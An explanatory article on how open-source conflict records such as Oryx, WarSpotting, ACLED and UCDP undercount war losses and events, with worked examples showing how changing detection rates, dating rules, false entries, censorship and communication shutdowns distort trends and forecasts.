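# Undercounting in open-source conflict data and the forecasts built on it

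## What conflict event records are and how an event gets into one

A conflict event record is a list of events in a war or political struggle, such as clashes, bombings, killings and vehicle losses, that researchers or volunteers compile from news reports, social media posts, videos, satellite images and accounts from people at the scene. Working with this kind of public material is called open-source intelligence, or OSINT. Governments, aid agencies and journalists use these records to follow a war as it happens, and some also use them to forecast. Compilers can't list an attack that left no report or picture, so the totals are minimums, and the share of missing events varies by place and month.

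Four records matter most here. Oryx's *Attack On Europe* (2022), a very long page on a military blog, and WarSpotting, a searchable database, list equipment lost in Russia's war against Ukraine. Both are meant to have an image behind every entry. ACLED (Armed Conflict Location & Event Data) and UCDP (the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, at Uppsala University in Sweden) cover violence worldwide and draw mostly on written reports.

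### One tank's way onto a list

Take an invented case: a drone hits a Russian tank on a farm track in eastern Ukraine, and the tank burns out.

A destroyed tank enters an image-based list only if someone films or photographs it. The images may come from the drone that hit it, a second drone circling above, or a soldier who walks past the wreck a month later. If the tank burns behind the Russian line and a recovery crew tows it away before anyone records it, the list will never include it.

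Whoever has the footage then has to publish it before it can add anything to the list. Much of it appears on social media, some within hours. Some is never published, because Ukrainians have held images back for fear of giving away their tactics.

Next, a volunteer has to come across the post. Early in the war, according to The Independent's *‘I can’t keep up’*, two analysts, Stijn Mitzer and Joost Oliemans, were running Oryx in their spare time, posting finds as they went, and had more material than they could handle. The page now lists six compilers. On WarSpotting, anyone who sees a picture of a loss that seems new can upload it, and the site's administrators decide whether to publish it.

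The volunteer must also work out whether the tank is already on the list. One wreck can appear in dozens of pictures, taken from different sides and in different weather, with and without its turret. New Lines Magazine's *How Open-Source Data Got the Russia-Ukraine War Right*, written in the first weeks of the invasion, describes Russian and pro-Russian media teams repeatedly posting the same destroyed or captured vehicles from different angles. To spot duplicates, the volunteer compares the damage, the markings, the trees and the road. The volunteer can still overcount by taking two pictures of one tank for two tanks, or undercount by taking two similar wrecks in one field for one.

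Oryx's compilers then try to identify the vehicle's type and owner. If a tank is too badly burned for anyone to tell the exact model, they can still list it under a heading such as "Unknown T-54/55", which had eight entries in August 2026. But if they cannot establish a vehicle's origin, they leave it out. Both armies drive Soviet-designed T-72s, so a wreck with no legible markings on disputed ground may well be excluded, even though the picture clearly shows a destroyed tank.

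Finally, the compilers give the tank a status and, on some lists, a date. Oryx sorts losses into destroyed, damaged, abandoned and captured. Its compilers note that many abandoned vehicles are later captured or destroyed, so a tank's status can change.

### Oryx and WarSpotting

Oryx deliberately excludes loitering munitions (drones that circle and then dive onto a target), decoy drones, civilian vehicles and derelict equipment. If Russia captures a Ukrainian tank and then loses it in battle, Oryx counts the tank once, as a Ukrainian loss. This prevents double listing, so the Russian total differs slightly from the number of vehicles Russian crews lost.

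The Russian list, compiled by Janovsky, Naalsio and colleagues, grew from 23,703 items on 28 June 2026 to 24,035 on 24 August. The number of tanks on it rose from 4,407 to 4,440.

| Status | All equipment, 28 June 2026 | All equipment, 24 August 2026 | Tanks, 28 June 2026 | Tanks, 24 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destroyed | 18,686 | 19,005 | 3,310 | 3,346 |
| Damaged | 988 | 999 | 164 | 165 |
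| Abandoned | 1,199 | 1,193 | 395 | 391 |
| Captured | 2,830 | 2,838 | 538 | 538 |
| Total | 23,703 | 24,035 | 4,407 | 4,440 |

The number of items listed as abandoned fell. The compilers therefore revise old entries as well as adding new ones, and readers can only know what the list contained on a given day if someone saved a copy that day. The losses also include 999 damaged items, some of which workshops may have repaired and returned to service. A companion list from Oryx (2022) covers Ukrainian equipment under the same rules and now has more than 11,600 items.

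Every entry on Oryx's list links to its picture, so outsiders can check each one. The Insider's *OSINT project Oryx puts Russia’s confirmed losses in Ukraine at 4,390 tanks* reported that the page had reached the maximum post length on Google's Blogger platform, which hosts it. The team got under the limit by trimming the data in the links, and Jakub Janovsky, one of the compilers, warned that this could make old entries harder for researchers to verify.

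The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Total russian combat losses in Ukraine as of November 25, 2026* (2026) put Russian tank losses at 12,507, close to three times the Oryx figure. The three months between the two dates explain only a small part of that gap. The ministry's number is an estimate by the General Staff of one of the warring armies, with no list of tanks that readers could check, so it cannot simply be treated as the true total that Oryx undercounts. Official claims can be far off. In spring 2022 Russia claimed to have destroyed 33 of Ukraine's Bayraktar TB2 drones, which according to New Lines Magazine was well above the number Ukraine had ever received.

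WarSpotting also requires photographic evidence from the open web, and its administrators are blunt about the limits of that. To the question of whether anyone can trust the data, WarSpotting's *About us* answers "No it can't", because people can forge or misattribute photos and because the pictures online come nowhere near the real losses. (The same answer adds that the data may still be closer to reality than any official claim.)

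For forecasting, WarSpotting's most important rule is how it dates a loss. According to WarSpotting's *Analytics*, the recorded date is that of the earliest photo evidence, which may be weeks away from the day of the loss. Another page on the site says more loosely that the date comes from photo evidence or a situation report and can be months off, but gives no rule for choosing between the two. Suppose a tank burns on 3 March in a field that neither side can enter, and the first picture appears on 24 April, after one side has taken the field. WarSpotting records the loss in April. If thirty wrecks in that field have the same dates, thirty March losses are counted in April, and a monthly chart shows a spike caused by the front moving rather than by unusual fighting.

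Oryx lists no dates beside its entries. The closest thing to a date is in the file names of some linked images, such as one of a destroyed T-62 that ends in "11-02-24". A user who wants a time series from Oryx has to compare saved copies, which shows only the net number of items that the compilers added between two downloads. From 28 June to 24 August that was 332, including 96 armoured combat vehicles. Some of those items may have been lost years earlier. A loss can thus have one date for when it happened, another for when its first picture appeared and a third for when someone entered it. WarSpotting's charts use the date of the first picture, while growth in the Oryx total reflects the date of entry.

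### ACLED and UCDP

ACLED is a non-profit organisation that began in 2005 as part of the doctoral work of Clionadh Raleigh, a political scientist. Its researchers record battles, explosions, attacks on civilians, riots and protests, along with some politically important non-violent developments. For each event they note the date, place, actors, type and any reported deaths. They can record an event without an image, based on a news story, a government statement, a post from a social media account they have vetted, or information from one of more than fifty local partner organisations. They read more than 1,200 non-English sources in over a hundred languages, and ACLED publishes new data every week.

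ACLED records events whether or not anyone was killed. Each event is one type of encounter between the same actors in one place on one day, so a three-day battle in one town counts as three events. When a report gives only a rough time, such as "last week", the researchers pick a date within that span and add a code showing how precise it is. Coverage starts in 1997 for African countries, 2016 for most of the Middle East, 2020 for Western Europe and 2021 for Canada, so a forecaster has 23 more years of data for Nigeria than for France.

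UCDP has much stricter criteria for accepting an event. An organised actor must have used armed force against another organised actor or against civilians, and at least one person must have died directly from it, at a place and time that the researchers can identify. Deaths from hunger or disease caused by the war do not count. UCDP sorts the events it accepts into conflicts with a government on at least one side, conflicts between armed groups with no government involved, and one-sided attacks on civilians. A pair of opponents, or a group attacking civilians, appears in the yearly conflict lists only once it has caused 25 deaths in a calendar year. For each event, UCDP gives a best, a low and a high estimate of the deaths. If the sources give only a range of days, it records a start date and an end date.

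UCDP releases its full data once a year, after its researchers have reviewed the previous year's events. Since that is too slow for following a war, UCDP also publishes a provisional set of candidate events each month, about a month behind. Some turn out not to meet the definition, or their death counts change, and the annual release then replaces them.

Each dataset would record the burning tank differently under its own rules. Suppose its crew of three died and a drone video of the strike went online. Oryx records one tank. ACLED may record one event if a source reports the strike. If the only report describes a day of fighting around the nearest village, ACLED may instead record a single clash that includes the strike. UCDP records three deaths if a source mentions the crew, and otherwise may record nothing. One of these series can therefore rise while another stays flat, without either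 being wrong.

### Who forecasts from these records

Some of the heaviest users build early-warning systems. ACLED publishes tools that flag local surges in violence and countries where violence is likely to rise. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre uses ACLED data in its Global Conflict Risk Index, which helps the European Union judge where crises may come next. Researchers in Uppsala and Oslo run VIEWS, which uses UCDP's data to predict how many people will die in fighting in each country, month by month, up to three years ahead. Aid agencies want these forecasts so they can place staff and supplies before fighting reaches an area.

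Adding data on violence does not always improve a forecast. When the political scientist Jay Ulfelder added ACLED data to a model of coup risk, its predictions did not improve.

Military analysts use the equipment lists to judge what an army can still do. An article from the U.S. Army's *Historical Armor Losses* treated the losses in Oryx's figures for 1 June 2025 (4,030 main battle tanks and 8,833 armoured fighting vehicles) as a critical factor in Russia's inability to gather armour in large formations. New Lines Magazine claimed that such data help in assessing trends and narrowing down likely short-term outcomes but cannot predict how a war will end. Other forecasters instead try to predict the equipment totals themselves.

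### Five terms

An *event* is one attack, clash, death or equipment loss that happened, whether or not anyone recorded it. The *record* is the set of events in a dataset, and the *recorded count* is the number of those events for a given place and period. The *true count* is the number of events that happened and fit the dataset's own definition, so omitting a protest without deaths from UCDP or a wrecked civilian car from Oryx is not undercounting.

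The *detection share* is the fraction of the true count that reaches the record. In an invented example, an army loses twenty tanks in one district in a month. Nobody films four of them, the footage of three more never leaves the unit that shot it, volunteers overlook the posts about two, and one wreck shows no sign of which side owned it. The other ten reach the record, so the detection share is one half. If the volunteers also mistake two pictures of the same wreck for two tanks, the recorded count is eleven, but the detection share is still one half, because the extra entry is a false positive that corresponds to no additional tank. Faked losses and losses credited to the wrong side are also false positives.

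The *forecast target* is the quantity being forecast, which with these data can be either the future record or the future true count. "How many Russian tanks will Oryx list on 31 December?" is about the record, so the answer depends on what people film, post, find and enter by then, including tanks destroyed long before. "How many tanks will Russia have lost by 31 December?" is about the true count, which no list will ever record exactly. A forecaster can do well on the first question and badly on the second, for instance by correctly guessing that fewer people will be filming.

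## What a confirmed count says about the true number

Let N stand for the true count, p for the detection share and R for the recorded count. As long as every entry on the list is genuine,

R = p × N

The equation R = pN holds by definition, because p is the fraction of the true number N that was recorded. If an army lost twenty tanks in a district and ten of them were listed, then N = 20, p = 0.5 and R = 10. Dividing R by p would give the true count, but the list contains only R.

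Since p cannot be more than 1, N cannot be smaller than R, so R is a lower bound. It sets no upper limit, because p could be very small. Oryx had 4,440 Russian tanks on its list in August 2026. If the volunteers had recorded nine losses in ten, the true count would be about 4,930, and if they had recorded half, 8,880. The Ukrainian defence ministry's figure of 12,507, from three months later, would require a detection share of about 0.36. The list does not rule out any of these totals. An upper limit has to come from other information, such as the size of the fleet, because an army can't lose more tanks than it started with plus those it has since built, captured or taken out of storage.

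A minimum can still settle a question, even when p is unknown. *How Many T-90M Tanks does Russia Produce?* (2025), by the open-source investigators of the Conflict Intelligence Team (CIT), estimates that Russia had 65 to 85 T-90Ms, its newest tank in regular production, when the invasion began in February 2022, plus ten at a tank school. It puts losses since then at more than 130. Even if Russia started with 95 and has lost them all, it must have added at least 35, either new or converted from older T-90s. The 130 may include a few damaged tanks that went back into service, but the lowest count CIT gives for confirmed losses is 110, which still leaves 15 extra tanks.

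It is much harder to estimate how many more than 35 Russia added. In 2025, analysts' guesses ranged from "almost none" to "a lot", according to Euromaidan Press' *How many T-90M tanks is Russia building* (2025). One of CIT's calculations shows how much estimated losses depend on p, the share of losses that volunteers confirm. If p is 75%, a figure the group had used in 2022, then 115 to 120 confirmed T-90Ms mean 153 to 160 lost. If p is 50%, the same list would mean 230 to 240.

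A forecaster can use the confirmed count alone to judge whether losses have passed a threshold below it. Russia has lost at least 4,000 tanks, unless several hundred of Oryx's entries are false. Whether it has lost 6,000 depends on p, the share of losses that Oryx records.

### What happens to a trend

Suppose an army loses 100 tanks in one month and 120 in the next. Open-source trackers confirm 70% of the losses in the first month but only 50% in the second, after one side stops releasing drone footage. The confirmed count falls from 70 to 60 even though the true number rose.

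| | First month | Second month | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| True count N | 100 | 120 | up 20% |
| Detection share p | 0.7 | 0.5 | down 29% |
| Recorded count R | 70 | 60 | down 14% |

The army's losses rose while the record fell. In general, the growth factor of the record is the true growth factor times the change in the detection share:

R₂ / R₁ = (N₂ / N₁) × (p₂ / p₁)

In the example, 60/70 = 1.2 × 0.714, or about 0.86.

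A forecaster would see only the 70 and the 60. Suppose they know only that p lies between 0.5 and 0.9 in each month. Then true losses could have fallen 52%, from 140 to 67, if p climbed from 0.5 to 0.9, or risen 54%, from 78 to 120, if p fell from 0.9 to 0.5. With that range for p, the month-to-month change in the record can differ from the true change by a factor of up to 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 in either direction. The forecaster can therefore tell whether true losses rose or fell only if the recorded count rises by more than 80% or falls by more than 44%.

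That is the worst case, since it lets p move from one end of its range to the other within a month. Only the change in p affects the trend, because its level cancels out of the formula. A list that catches a steady 20% of losses gives the trend exactly, while one whose share slips from 95% to 75% makes a flat month look like a drop of about a fifth. So a forecaster gains more from evidence that p has been stable than from a good estimate of its level. If p changed by no more than a factor of 1.1, the fall from 70 to 60 would mean a true fall of between 6% and 22%.

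Undercounting preserves trends if p is constant. This is a strict condition, because the p of a whole war is an average over many places and changes when the fighting moves. Suppose drones film 80% of tank losses in one district and 40% in another every month. If 80 of 100 losses happen in the well-filmed district one month, the record contains 72. If 80 of 100 happen in the other district the next month, it contains 48. The recorded count has fallen by a third, although the army lost just as many tanks and the share filmed in each district stayed the same.

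Chance also moves p when the numbers are small. If twenty losses occur in a month and each has an even chance of reaching the list, the recorded count will fall between 6 and 14 about 96% of the time. Posting habits add a weekly pattern. In *Forecasting Russian Equipment Losses Using Time Series and Deep Learning Models*, Teagan (2025) found weekend lulls and Monday surges in daily WarSpotting data, and took one model's output as a sign that reporting practices now shape the visible losses more than combat does.

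### Shares between types

Analysts often want to know what an army is losing as well as how much. For two types of vehicle, A and B, the formula becomes

R(A) / R(B) = [N(A) / N(B)] × [p(A) / p(B)]

The mix of old and new equipment in a confirmed count matches the true mix only if the count includes the same share of each type's losses. If a hypothetical army loses 10 new tanks and 90 old ones, new tanks make up 10% of its losses. If the count includes 80% of the new tanks and half of the old ones, it will contain 8 new and 45 old, and new tanks will appear to make up about 15%.

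Krpec, Chovančík and Ilavská (2026), in *Open Source Intelligence (OSINT) and the fog of war*, used shares like these to estimate how many armoured vehicles Russia builds. They estimated the fleet of each type for each period from February 2022 to mid-2024 by starting with the pre-war stock, adding what experts think Russia built, upgraded and took out of storage, and subtracting the confirmed losses. If the experts are right about production, new models should make up about the same share of the losses as of the fleet. Where new models made up a much smaller share of the losses, they cut the production estimates until the two shares matched.

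The gaps were large for three types: the newer versions of the T-72B3 tank, the BMP-3M infantry fighting vehicle (a troop carrier with its own gun) and the Msta-SM2 self-propelled howitzer. The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, shows how many times less likely each type would have to be to appear on the list than other vehicles if the experts' production estimates were right.

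| Type | Expected share of fleet | Share of confirmed losses | Factor needed to explain the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-72B3 (2014, 2016 and 2022 models) | 22–23% of tanks | fell from 17% to under 10% | more than 2.5 |
| BMP-3M, 2024 | 11.4% of infantry fighting vehicles | 0.6% | about 21 |
| Msta-SM2 | more than double its share of losses | under 7% of self-propelled howitzers | more than 2 |

They concluded that Russia's output of BMP-3Ms was about a tenth of what experts believed, and that the same might be true of the T-72B3. Their estimate for all tanks was about 150 in 2022, roughly a third of the expert figure, and about 250 in 2023, roughly half. In 2021 Russia had produced or modernised about 240 tanks.

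To estimate the fleet from its losses, they have to assume that a new vehicle is as likely to be hit as an old one, and that the hit is as likely to be recorded. They defend the first assumption at some length, arguing that a newer tank may have better protection but commanders send it to the most dangerous places. They say less about the second, which they discuss in connection with howitzers. Howitzers often burn far behind the front, where few are filmed. They write that the ratio between types "remains intact even with a smaller sample", and that the losses of other modern systems show that cameras do reach that far. But if the missing howitzers are mostly those that fire from furthest back, rather than a random sample, the mix stays wrong however large the sample gets.

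Krpec and colleagues do not test whether volunteers record all vehicle types equally well. People may photograph striking vehicles, such as a burning T-90M, more often than others, and CIT points out that both armies choose their most dramatic drone hits for publication. If new models are overrepresented for this reason, they make up a smaller share of true losses than of recorded ones, and the method should have put production lower still. Recording bias could explain why the method's estimate is below the experts' only if new models were missing from the list more often than old ones.

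The record has 0.6 BMP-3Ms for every 99.4 other infantry fighting vehicles, while the expected fleet has 11.4 for every 88.6, so the two ratios differ by a factor of 21. Differences in filming are very unlikely to account for that on their own. But slightly safer positions and slightly fewer cameras could together explain a factor of two or two and a half, as with the Msta-SM2 and the T-72B3.

Trophy photographs weaken another part of the argument more. The method works only if Russia sends new equipment to the front almost as soon as it leaves the factory, since a tank in reserve can't appear among the losses. As evidence that it does, Krpec and colleagues point out that modern systems, such as Ka-52 helicopters and S-400 air-defence missiles, make up a larger share of the losses than of the pre-war stock. But eagerness to photograph modern systems would produce the same pattern even if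 Russia were holding some of its new equipment back.

Identification errors can also distort the shares, and may make new models' share of losses look too small. Volunteers tell a modernised vehicle from its older version by fittings such as sights and armour blocks, which a fire can destroy. In the June 2026 copy of the list by Janovsky and colleagues, 58 of the 318 T-62 tanks have no stated variant. Of those 58, 53 are listed as destroyed, compared with 100 of the 153 tanks identified as T-62Ms. If volunteers also enter some burned BMP-3Ms as ordinary BMP-3s, the list overstates the older type's share. Krpec and colleagues did find more old BMP-3s among the losses than expected, and took this as a sign that Russia was not modernising them.

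CIT interpreted much the same loss records in the opposite way. T-90s made up 6–7% of recorded tank losses, but CIT estimated that T-90Ms were about 15% of the tanks in service. It attributed the difference to cautious use, saying that crews fire T-90Ms from concealed positions more often than they take them into assaults, and that the airborne troops and marines who do much of the assaulting mostly have other tanks. By these figures, another tank would be about two and a half times as likely as a T-90M to become a confirmed loss, which is about the size of the whole T-72B3 gap.

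Both readings fit because a type's recorded losses depend on the product of three unknowns: how many vehicles exist, how likely each one is to be hit, and how likely a hit is to be listed. Krpec and colleagues assume that the last two are equal across types and solve for production. CIT estimates production from other evidence, such as factory capacity, machinery tenders and videos of trains loaded with tanks, and solves for the risk. The loss record can't show which is right.

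Neither the production estimate's agreement with the loss record nor its narrow confidence intervals support it. The researchers adjusted the final scenario until it agreed with the loss record. The intervals are narrow because the researchers calculated them from the reliability of the sources, and photographs of wrecks count as very reliable. But a list can undercount one type of vehicle even when a sound photograph supports every entry.

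An estimate that relies less on wrecks suggests that Russia fielded more T-72B3s. *Russia regenerates its tank force* (2025), from the defence-intelligence company Janes, estimates that the T-72B3 family shrank only from 1,200 tanks in early 2022 to 1,100 in September 2025, while the T-90M fleet grew from 50 to 500. CIT cites 1,300 to 1,600 confirmed tank losses for 2022. If 17% of those were newer T-72B3s, Russia lost more than 200 of them that year and must have replaced at least half to end up only 100 short. This is hard to reconcile with the "virtually negligible new fielded stock" that Krpec and colleagues describe. However, Janes relies partly on Russian defence ministry data, and its figures run more than a year past those of Krpec and colleagues, so some of the replacements may have come later. The make-up of the losses is good evidence that Russia was fielding very few BMP-3Ms up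 to mid-2024, but weak evidence about the T-72B3.

### When the minimum fails

Everything so far assumes a list without false entries. With F false positives on it, the formula becomes

R = p × N + F

and the safe minimum drops from R to R − F. The record exceeds the true count only if the false entries outnumber the events that it missed. In the district that lost twenty tanks and had ten on the list, it would take eleven false entries to push the record past the truth. For a poorly covered war, then, even a careless list will usually sit below the true count. The danger is greatest where coverage is almost complete. If a navy loses ten ships and a list has all ten, one duplicate is enough.

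Allowing for errors in the count gives a defensible minimum. If, hypothetically, one in twenty of Oryx's 4,440 tanks were a duplicate or a mistake, 4,218 would still be genuine.

Crediting a loss to the wrong side can make that side's count too high to serve as a minimum, and it distorts the ratio between the two sides. Suppose Russia has lost 100 vehicles and Ukraine 50, and a list includes all of them but records five Ukrainian losses as Russian. The list shows 105 Russian losses and 45 Ukrainian ones, so the ratio rises from 2 to about 2.3, although the combined total of 150 is still right. Mistakes about type have a similar effect. Listing a T-72B as a T-72B3 can make the T-72B3 count too high without changing the count of tanks, so minimums are safer for broad categories than for narrow ones.

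Staged and fabricated images lead to records of events that never happened. *Russia is integrating AI models into its cognitive warfare campaign against Ukraine*, from the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, reports that Russian soldiers have slipped into places and conspicuously raised flags since at least September 2025 to exploit the methods of open-source mappers. More recently, Russian sources have used AI to insert soldiers with flags into real footage of places that no Russian soldier had reached, and have mixed these clips with authentic ones. Between 1 June and 30 August 2026, the institute's analysts saw at least 35 videos that they suspected had been altered with AI.

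One of the volunteers' main checks is to match a video's buildings and trees to satellite images to find out where it was shot. This check doesn't detect a figure inserted into real footage, because the buildings and trees are real. Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT's core assumptions* raises the same worry about video models that can imitate real locations from scratch.

Some fakes show attacks, which are closer to what conflict datasets record. In November 2026 a Russian blogger posted a clip of a supposed artillery strike in the Ukrainian town of Druzhkivka. Katola (2026) reports in *Russian forces keep faking sweeping advances with AI* that the Institute for the Study of War cites the clip as AI-doctored. A video showing damage to the Kerch Strait Bridge from a Ukrainian drone attack appeared a day later, and Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) identified it as AI-generated.

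Datasets built on press reports can also include fakes from sources that compilers have good reason to trust. The Decoder's *AI generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears* reports that Der Spiegel removed several pictures from its coverage of Iran because they were very likely AI-made. The pictures came from an agency called SalamPix through the French agency Abaca Press, and they also reached several other German newsrooms.

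None of these fakes added a vehicle to a loss list, and a long list is hard to distort with fakes. Someone would have to get more than 400 invented wrecks past Oryx's compilers to inflate the Russian tank total by a tenth. A count for one town in one week is much easier to distort, since two or three fakes could double it.

Suspicion of fakes can also lead compilers to reject genuine images. Brookings' *Generative AI as a weapon of war in Iran* describes open-source investigators who used supposed AI-detection tools to dismiss authentic images. Each such rejection by a compiler lowers p.

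A report of a real clash can still give an inflated death count. Euromaidan Press' *ACLED reveals how Russia lies about Ukrainian army losses* explains that when the Russian defence ministry claims to have killed 150 or 300 Ukrainians and nobody can verify it, ACLED's researchers enter 10 deaths, mark the entry as low in accuracy and name the ministry as the source. They do this "so as not to create false trends". Ukrainian claims are easier to check, and often differ from ACLED's numbers only because they include the wounded.

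ACLED's figure of 10 deaths for such a claim is a convention. It is 30 too low if 40 soldiers died and 10 too high if nobody died. Fifty such claims in a month add 500 deaths to the data regardless of how many soldiers died, and sixty the next month add 600. ACLED's death total is therefore not a strict minimum, although the rule brings it much closer to one than the ministry's own numbers would. A user who needs a strict minimum can leave out the entries that rest on the ministry alone.

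### Old losses in a new month

Even a list with no false entries can show more losses in a month than the army suffered in that month. WarSpotting dates a loss by its earliest photo, which may be taken weeks after the loss. In another invented case, an army loses 60 tanks in March, and volunteers find March photographs of 15. In April the front moves, and drones photograph 30 more of the March wrecks. The army loses 20 more tanks in April, and photographs of 10 of those appear straight away, so the list shows 40 losses for April.

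| | March | April | Both months |
|---|---|---|---|
| True count | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Recorded count | 15 | 40 | 55 |

The record shows twice as many losses in April as actually occurred. The monthly chart shows losses more than doubling, when they fell by two thirds. The running total is still a minimum, with 55 of the 80 losses recorded. It will always be a minimum because a wreck can only be photographed after the loss, so every loss dated up to a given day had happened by that day.

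ACLED's running totals are slightly less reliable as lower bounds, because its researchers have to pick a date when a report is vague. They may date a 2 May event to the end of April. If a source gives only the month, they use the middle of that month, so the date can be about two weeks too early.

The guarantee covers only totals that go back to the start of the war. A count of "losses since 1 January" can include tanks destroyed in December. The growth of a list between two saved copies can also include earlier losses. Oryx's Russian total rose by 33 tanks between June and August 2026, but that doesn't prove that Russia lost even one tank in those eight weeks.

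## Where and when events go unrecorded

Forecasters can infer a trend from a record only while the detection share p stays constant, so it helps to know what changes p. For each cause, it matters which events are missed and whether they are recorded later. It matters even more whether p falls as violence increases, because the record then understates the increase and can even show a decrease.

### Distance from towns and phones

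An ambush on a rural road enters a dataset only if a survivor or passer-by can tell someone. Where there is no phone signal, the news may get no further than the next village. When a mobile network reaches a district, recorded violence there can rise simply because residents can now report it.

Reporters are scarce in such places too. The political scientist Stathis Kalyvas argued in 2004 that danger keeps observers of civil wars inside the main cities. ACLED looked for this urban bias in its African data. It kept only events with an exact location and counted an event as urban if its location matched a town of at least 100,000 people. Non-urban events made up 56% of the events reported by outlets outside Africa, 58% of those reported by national outlets and 62% of those reported by local ones.

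The differences look small, perhaps because international outlets get much of their news from national ones, and national outlets from local ones. If local outlets covered urban and rural events equally well, a rough calculation suggests that a rural event was a little over a fifth less likely than an urban one to reach the international press. Local outlets probably cover rural events less well, in which case the true disadvantage is larger.

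ACLED's check can't show how many rural events no outlet heard of, because its percentages describe only recorded events. Requiring an exact location probably also removed some rural events, since a report of an attack "near" a village is hard to place. Of the events that ACLED pieced together from several kinds of source, 73% were non-urban. ACLED warns that this may be because it can take several sources to locate a rural event, so the figure doesn't establish that more sources correct the bias.

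Miller, Kishi and colleagues (2022), who curate two large datasets, ACLED and the Global Terrorism Database, point out in *An agenda for addressing bias in conflict data* that a rural attack may be reported only on the radio or in a local language. Adding more international outlets does little to capture such attacks, since those outlets mostly report the same major events.

Aid groups recover some rural events by interviewing witnesses afterwards. For this reason, ACLED expected reports by non-governmental organisations to be much more rural than press reports, but the rural share was 59% in both. Distances don't change, so remoteness distorts a trend only when the fighting moves from the towns into the bush, or when the roads become too dangerous for the few people who used to report from there.

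### Ground that one side has closed

Kalyvas also argued that armed groups let in observers whom they consider loyal. A reporter travelling with the army sees what the rebels did to a village but is unlikely to see what the army did to the next one. Unrecorded events are therefore mostly violence by whoever controls the area. Miller and colleagues add that highly partisan outlets may systematically leave out violence by their own side, and that closed countries such as Eritrea and North Korea have little independent reporting.

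Satellite images can sometimes show violence in places that outsiders cannot reach. When the Rapid Support Forces, a Sudanese paramilitary group, took the city of El Fasher in October 2025, satellite images gave some of the earliest outside evidence of a massacre. Columbro (2026), in *Se si spengono i satelliti*, relays the view of Joseph Clark, a journalist at The Economist, that only sharp commercial images could have provided this evidence. In free public images, the people and the bloodstains on the streets would have been blurred pixels.

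Whether unrecorded events are eventually recorded depends largely on who ends up holding the territory. Investigators found the bodies in Bucha, outside Kyiv, because Russian troops withdrew in the spring of 2022. Had the troops stayed, the recorded number of killings there might still be close to zero. Records therefore tend to be fuller for places an army has lost than for places it has kept, even years later. Armies also block access to places they besiege or storm, so undercounting grows with the violence.

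### Censorship and fear

Witnesses sometimes photograph an event and have a working phone but don't publish the picture. Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026) reports that Gulf governments detained dozens of residents and foreigners while trying to suppress images of Iranian drone attacks on their territory. Iran blocked most Western media. Witnesses can publish their photographs once they feel safe, but they may have deleted them by then.

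Editors also filter events. Matthew Baum and Yuri Zhukov's *Filtering Revolution* (2015) compared how newspapers in 113 countries covered the 2011 uprising in Libya with data on the protests and violence there. Newspapers in non-democratic countries underreported protests and other non-violent action against the regime, largely ignored the government's atrocities, and gave too much space to those of the rebels. Newspapers in democracies showed the opposite pattern. Baum and Zhukov explain the difference by the pressures on editors, who favour the existing order where the state influences the press and otherwise prefer new and dramatic stories, which in 2011 meant the revolt.

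The Libyan study measures how outlets choose among known events, which is a milder problem than events nobody knows about. A dataset whose researchers read both kinds of newspaper will still include an atrocity that only one kind mentions. But the mix of sources determines which side looks more violent, and that mix changes over time. If a government closes the opposition newspapers in March, recorded government attacks may drop in April even if the number of attacks has not. Miller and colleagues stress that the fighting can reshape the press in this way. They see no clean remedy, because replacing lost sources and continuing without them both distort the trend.

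Limited reporting time and news space also leave events unrecorded, even without censorship. A correspondent who can file two stories a day will file two whether there were three attacks or thirty.

### Videos that platforms delete

Social media companies delete violent footage under their own rules, often automatically. In 2017 YouTube began using machine learning to find extremist material, and removed many videos in which Syrians had documented the war. Human Rights Watch's *"Video Unavailable"* (2020) checked 5,396 pieces of online content that the organisation had cited as evidence in its reports since 2007, and found that 619 (11%) were no longer available.

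A researcher had already seen and used those 619 clips, so deleting them makes old entries harder to check but does not remove those entries from the count. An undercount arises when the platform removes a clip before any compiler finds it. The 11% figure is weak evidence of how often that happens, because Human Rights Watch could only check clips that had survived long enough for it to cite them, and a machine may delete a clip within minutes.

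Deleted videos can be recovered if the uploader appeals or if a group such as the Syrian Archive has saved a copy. Losses are probably greatest for the bloodiest attacks, because footage of them is the most likely to break a platform's rules.

### Communications shutdowns

A communications shutdown stops most information from getting out at once. People can still film, but they can't upload, and reporters abroad can't call them. Shutdowns are awkward for forecasters because of when they happen.

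Anita Gohdes's *Pulling the Plug* (2015) compares daily killings by Syrian government forces on days when the country's internet was down with those on other days. It uses killings that local groups documented by name from the start of the uprising in March 2011 to September 2013. The outages included one from 29 November to 1 December 2012 and another that lasted most of a day in May 2013. Documented killings were significantly higher during outages, especially where the government was fighting armed opponents. Gohdes argues that the regime cut the network as part of larger offensives, to stop its opponents from coordinating.

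Outages might also hide killings, which would make documented killings an unreliable measure. Gohdes therefore used the overlap between the groups' lists to estimate how many deaths went undocumented before, during and after the outages. She found no sign that the regime was using the outages to conceal atrocities from outsiders. For Syria, then, the evidence is that killings rose during shutdowns and that the share documented didn't collapse.

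The Syrian result is reassuring only for records compiled in a similar way. The groups there collected names through people on the spot and could add a death, with its correct date, weeks afterwards. A dataset that relies on what appears online within a few days can't fill gaps this way. The national outages were also few and short, so the result is weak evidence about shutdowns that last for months.

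Iran's authorities imposed a near-total communications blackout in January 2026, after an uprising began the previous month. Columbia Journalism Review described the blackout in May 2026 as the longest in history. The worst of the killing came on 8 and 9 January, just as the network went down. By 11 January the Human Rights Activists News Agency (HRANA), a US-based group that confirms deaths through contacts in Iran, had counted just over 500 dead. A month later its count had passed 7,000, with thousands of cases still under review. Even if only half of those 7,000 people had died by 11 January, the early list contained about one in seven of them.

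On 21 January Iran's government put the number of dead at 3,117. Unless more than half of the entries in HRANA's later count are false, that figure is too low.

Suppose a dataset that counts attacks by week normally records 60% of them, and the government cuts the network in the third week, when it launches an offensive.

| Week | True count | Detection share | Recorded count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0.60 | 24 |
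| 2 | 45 | 0.60 | 27 |
| 3 (shutdown) | 120 | 0.15 | 18 |
| 4 | 50 | 0.60 | 30 |
| Total | 255 | 0.39 | 99 |

The most violent week has the lowest recorded count, so a model trained on this series would treat the offensive as a lull. A forecaster who had measured p accurately in ordinary weeks would divide the 99 recorded attacks by 0.6 and estimate 165, when there were 255. The share recorded over the whole month is only 0.39, because the week with the poorest coverage had nearly half the attacks. Whenever shutdowns coincide with offensives, a detection share measured in quiet times will be too high for the war as a whole.

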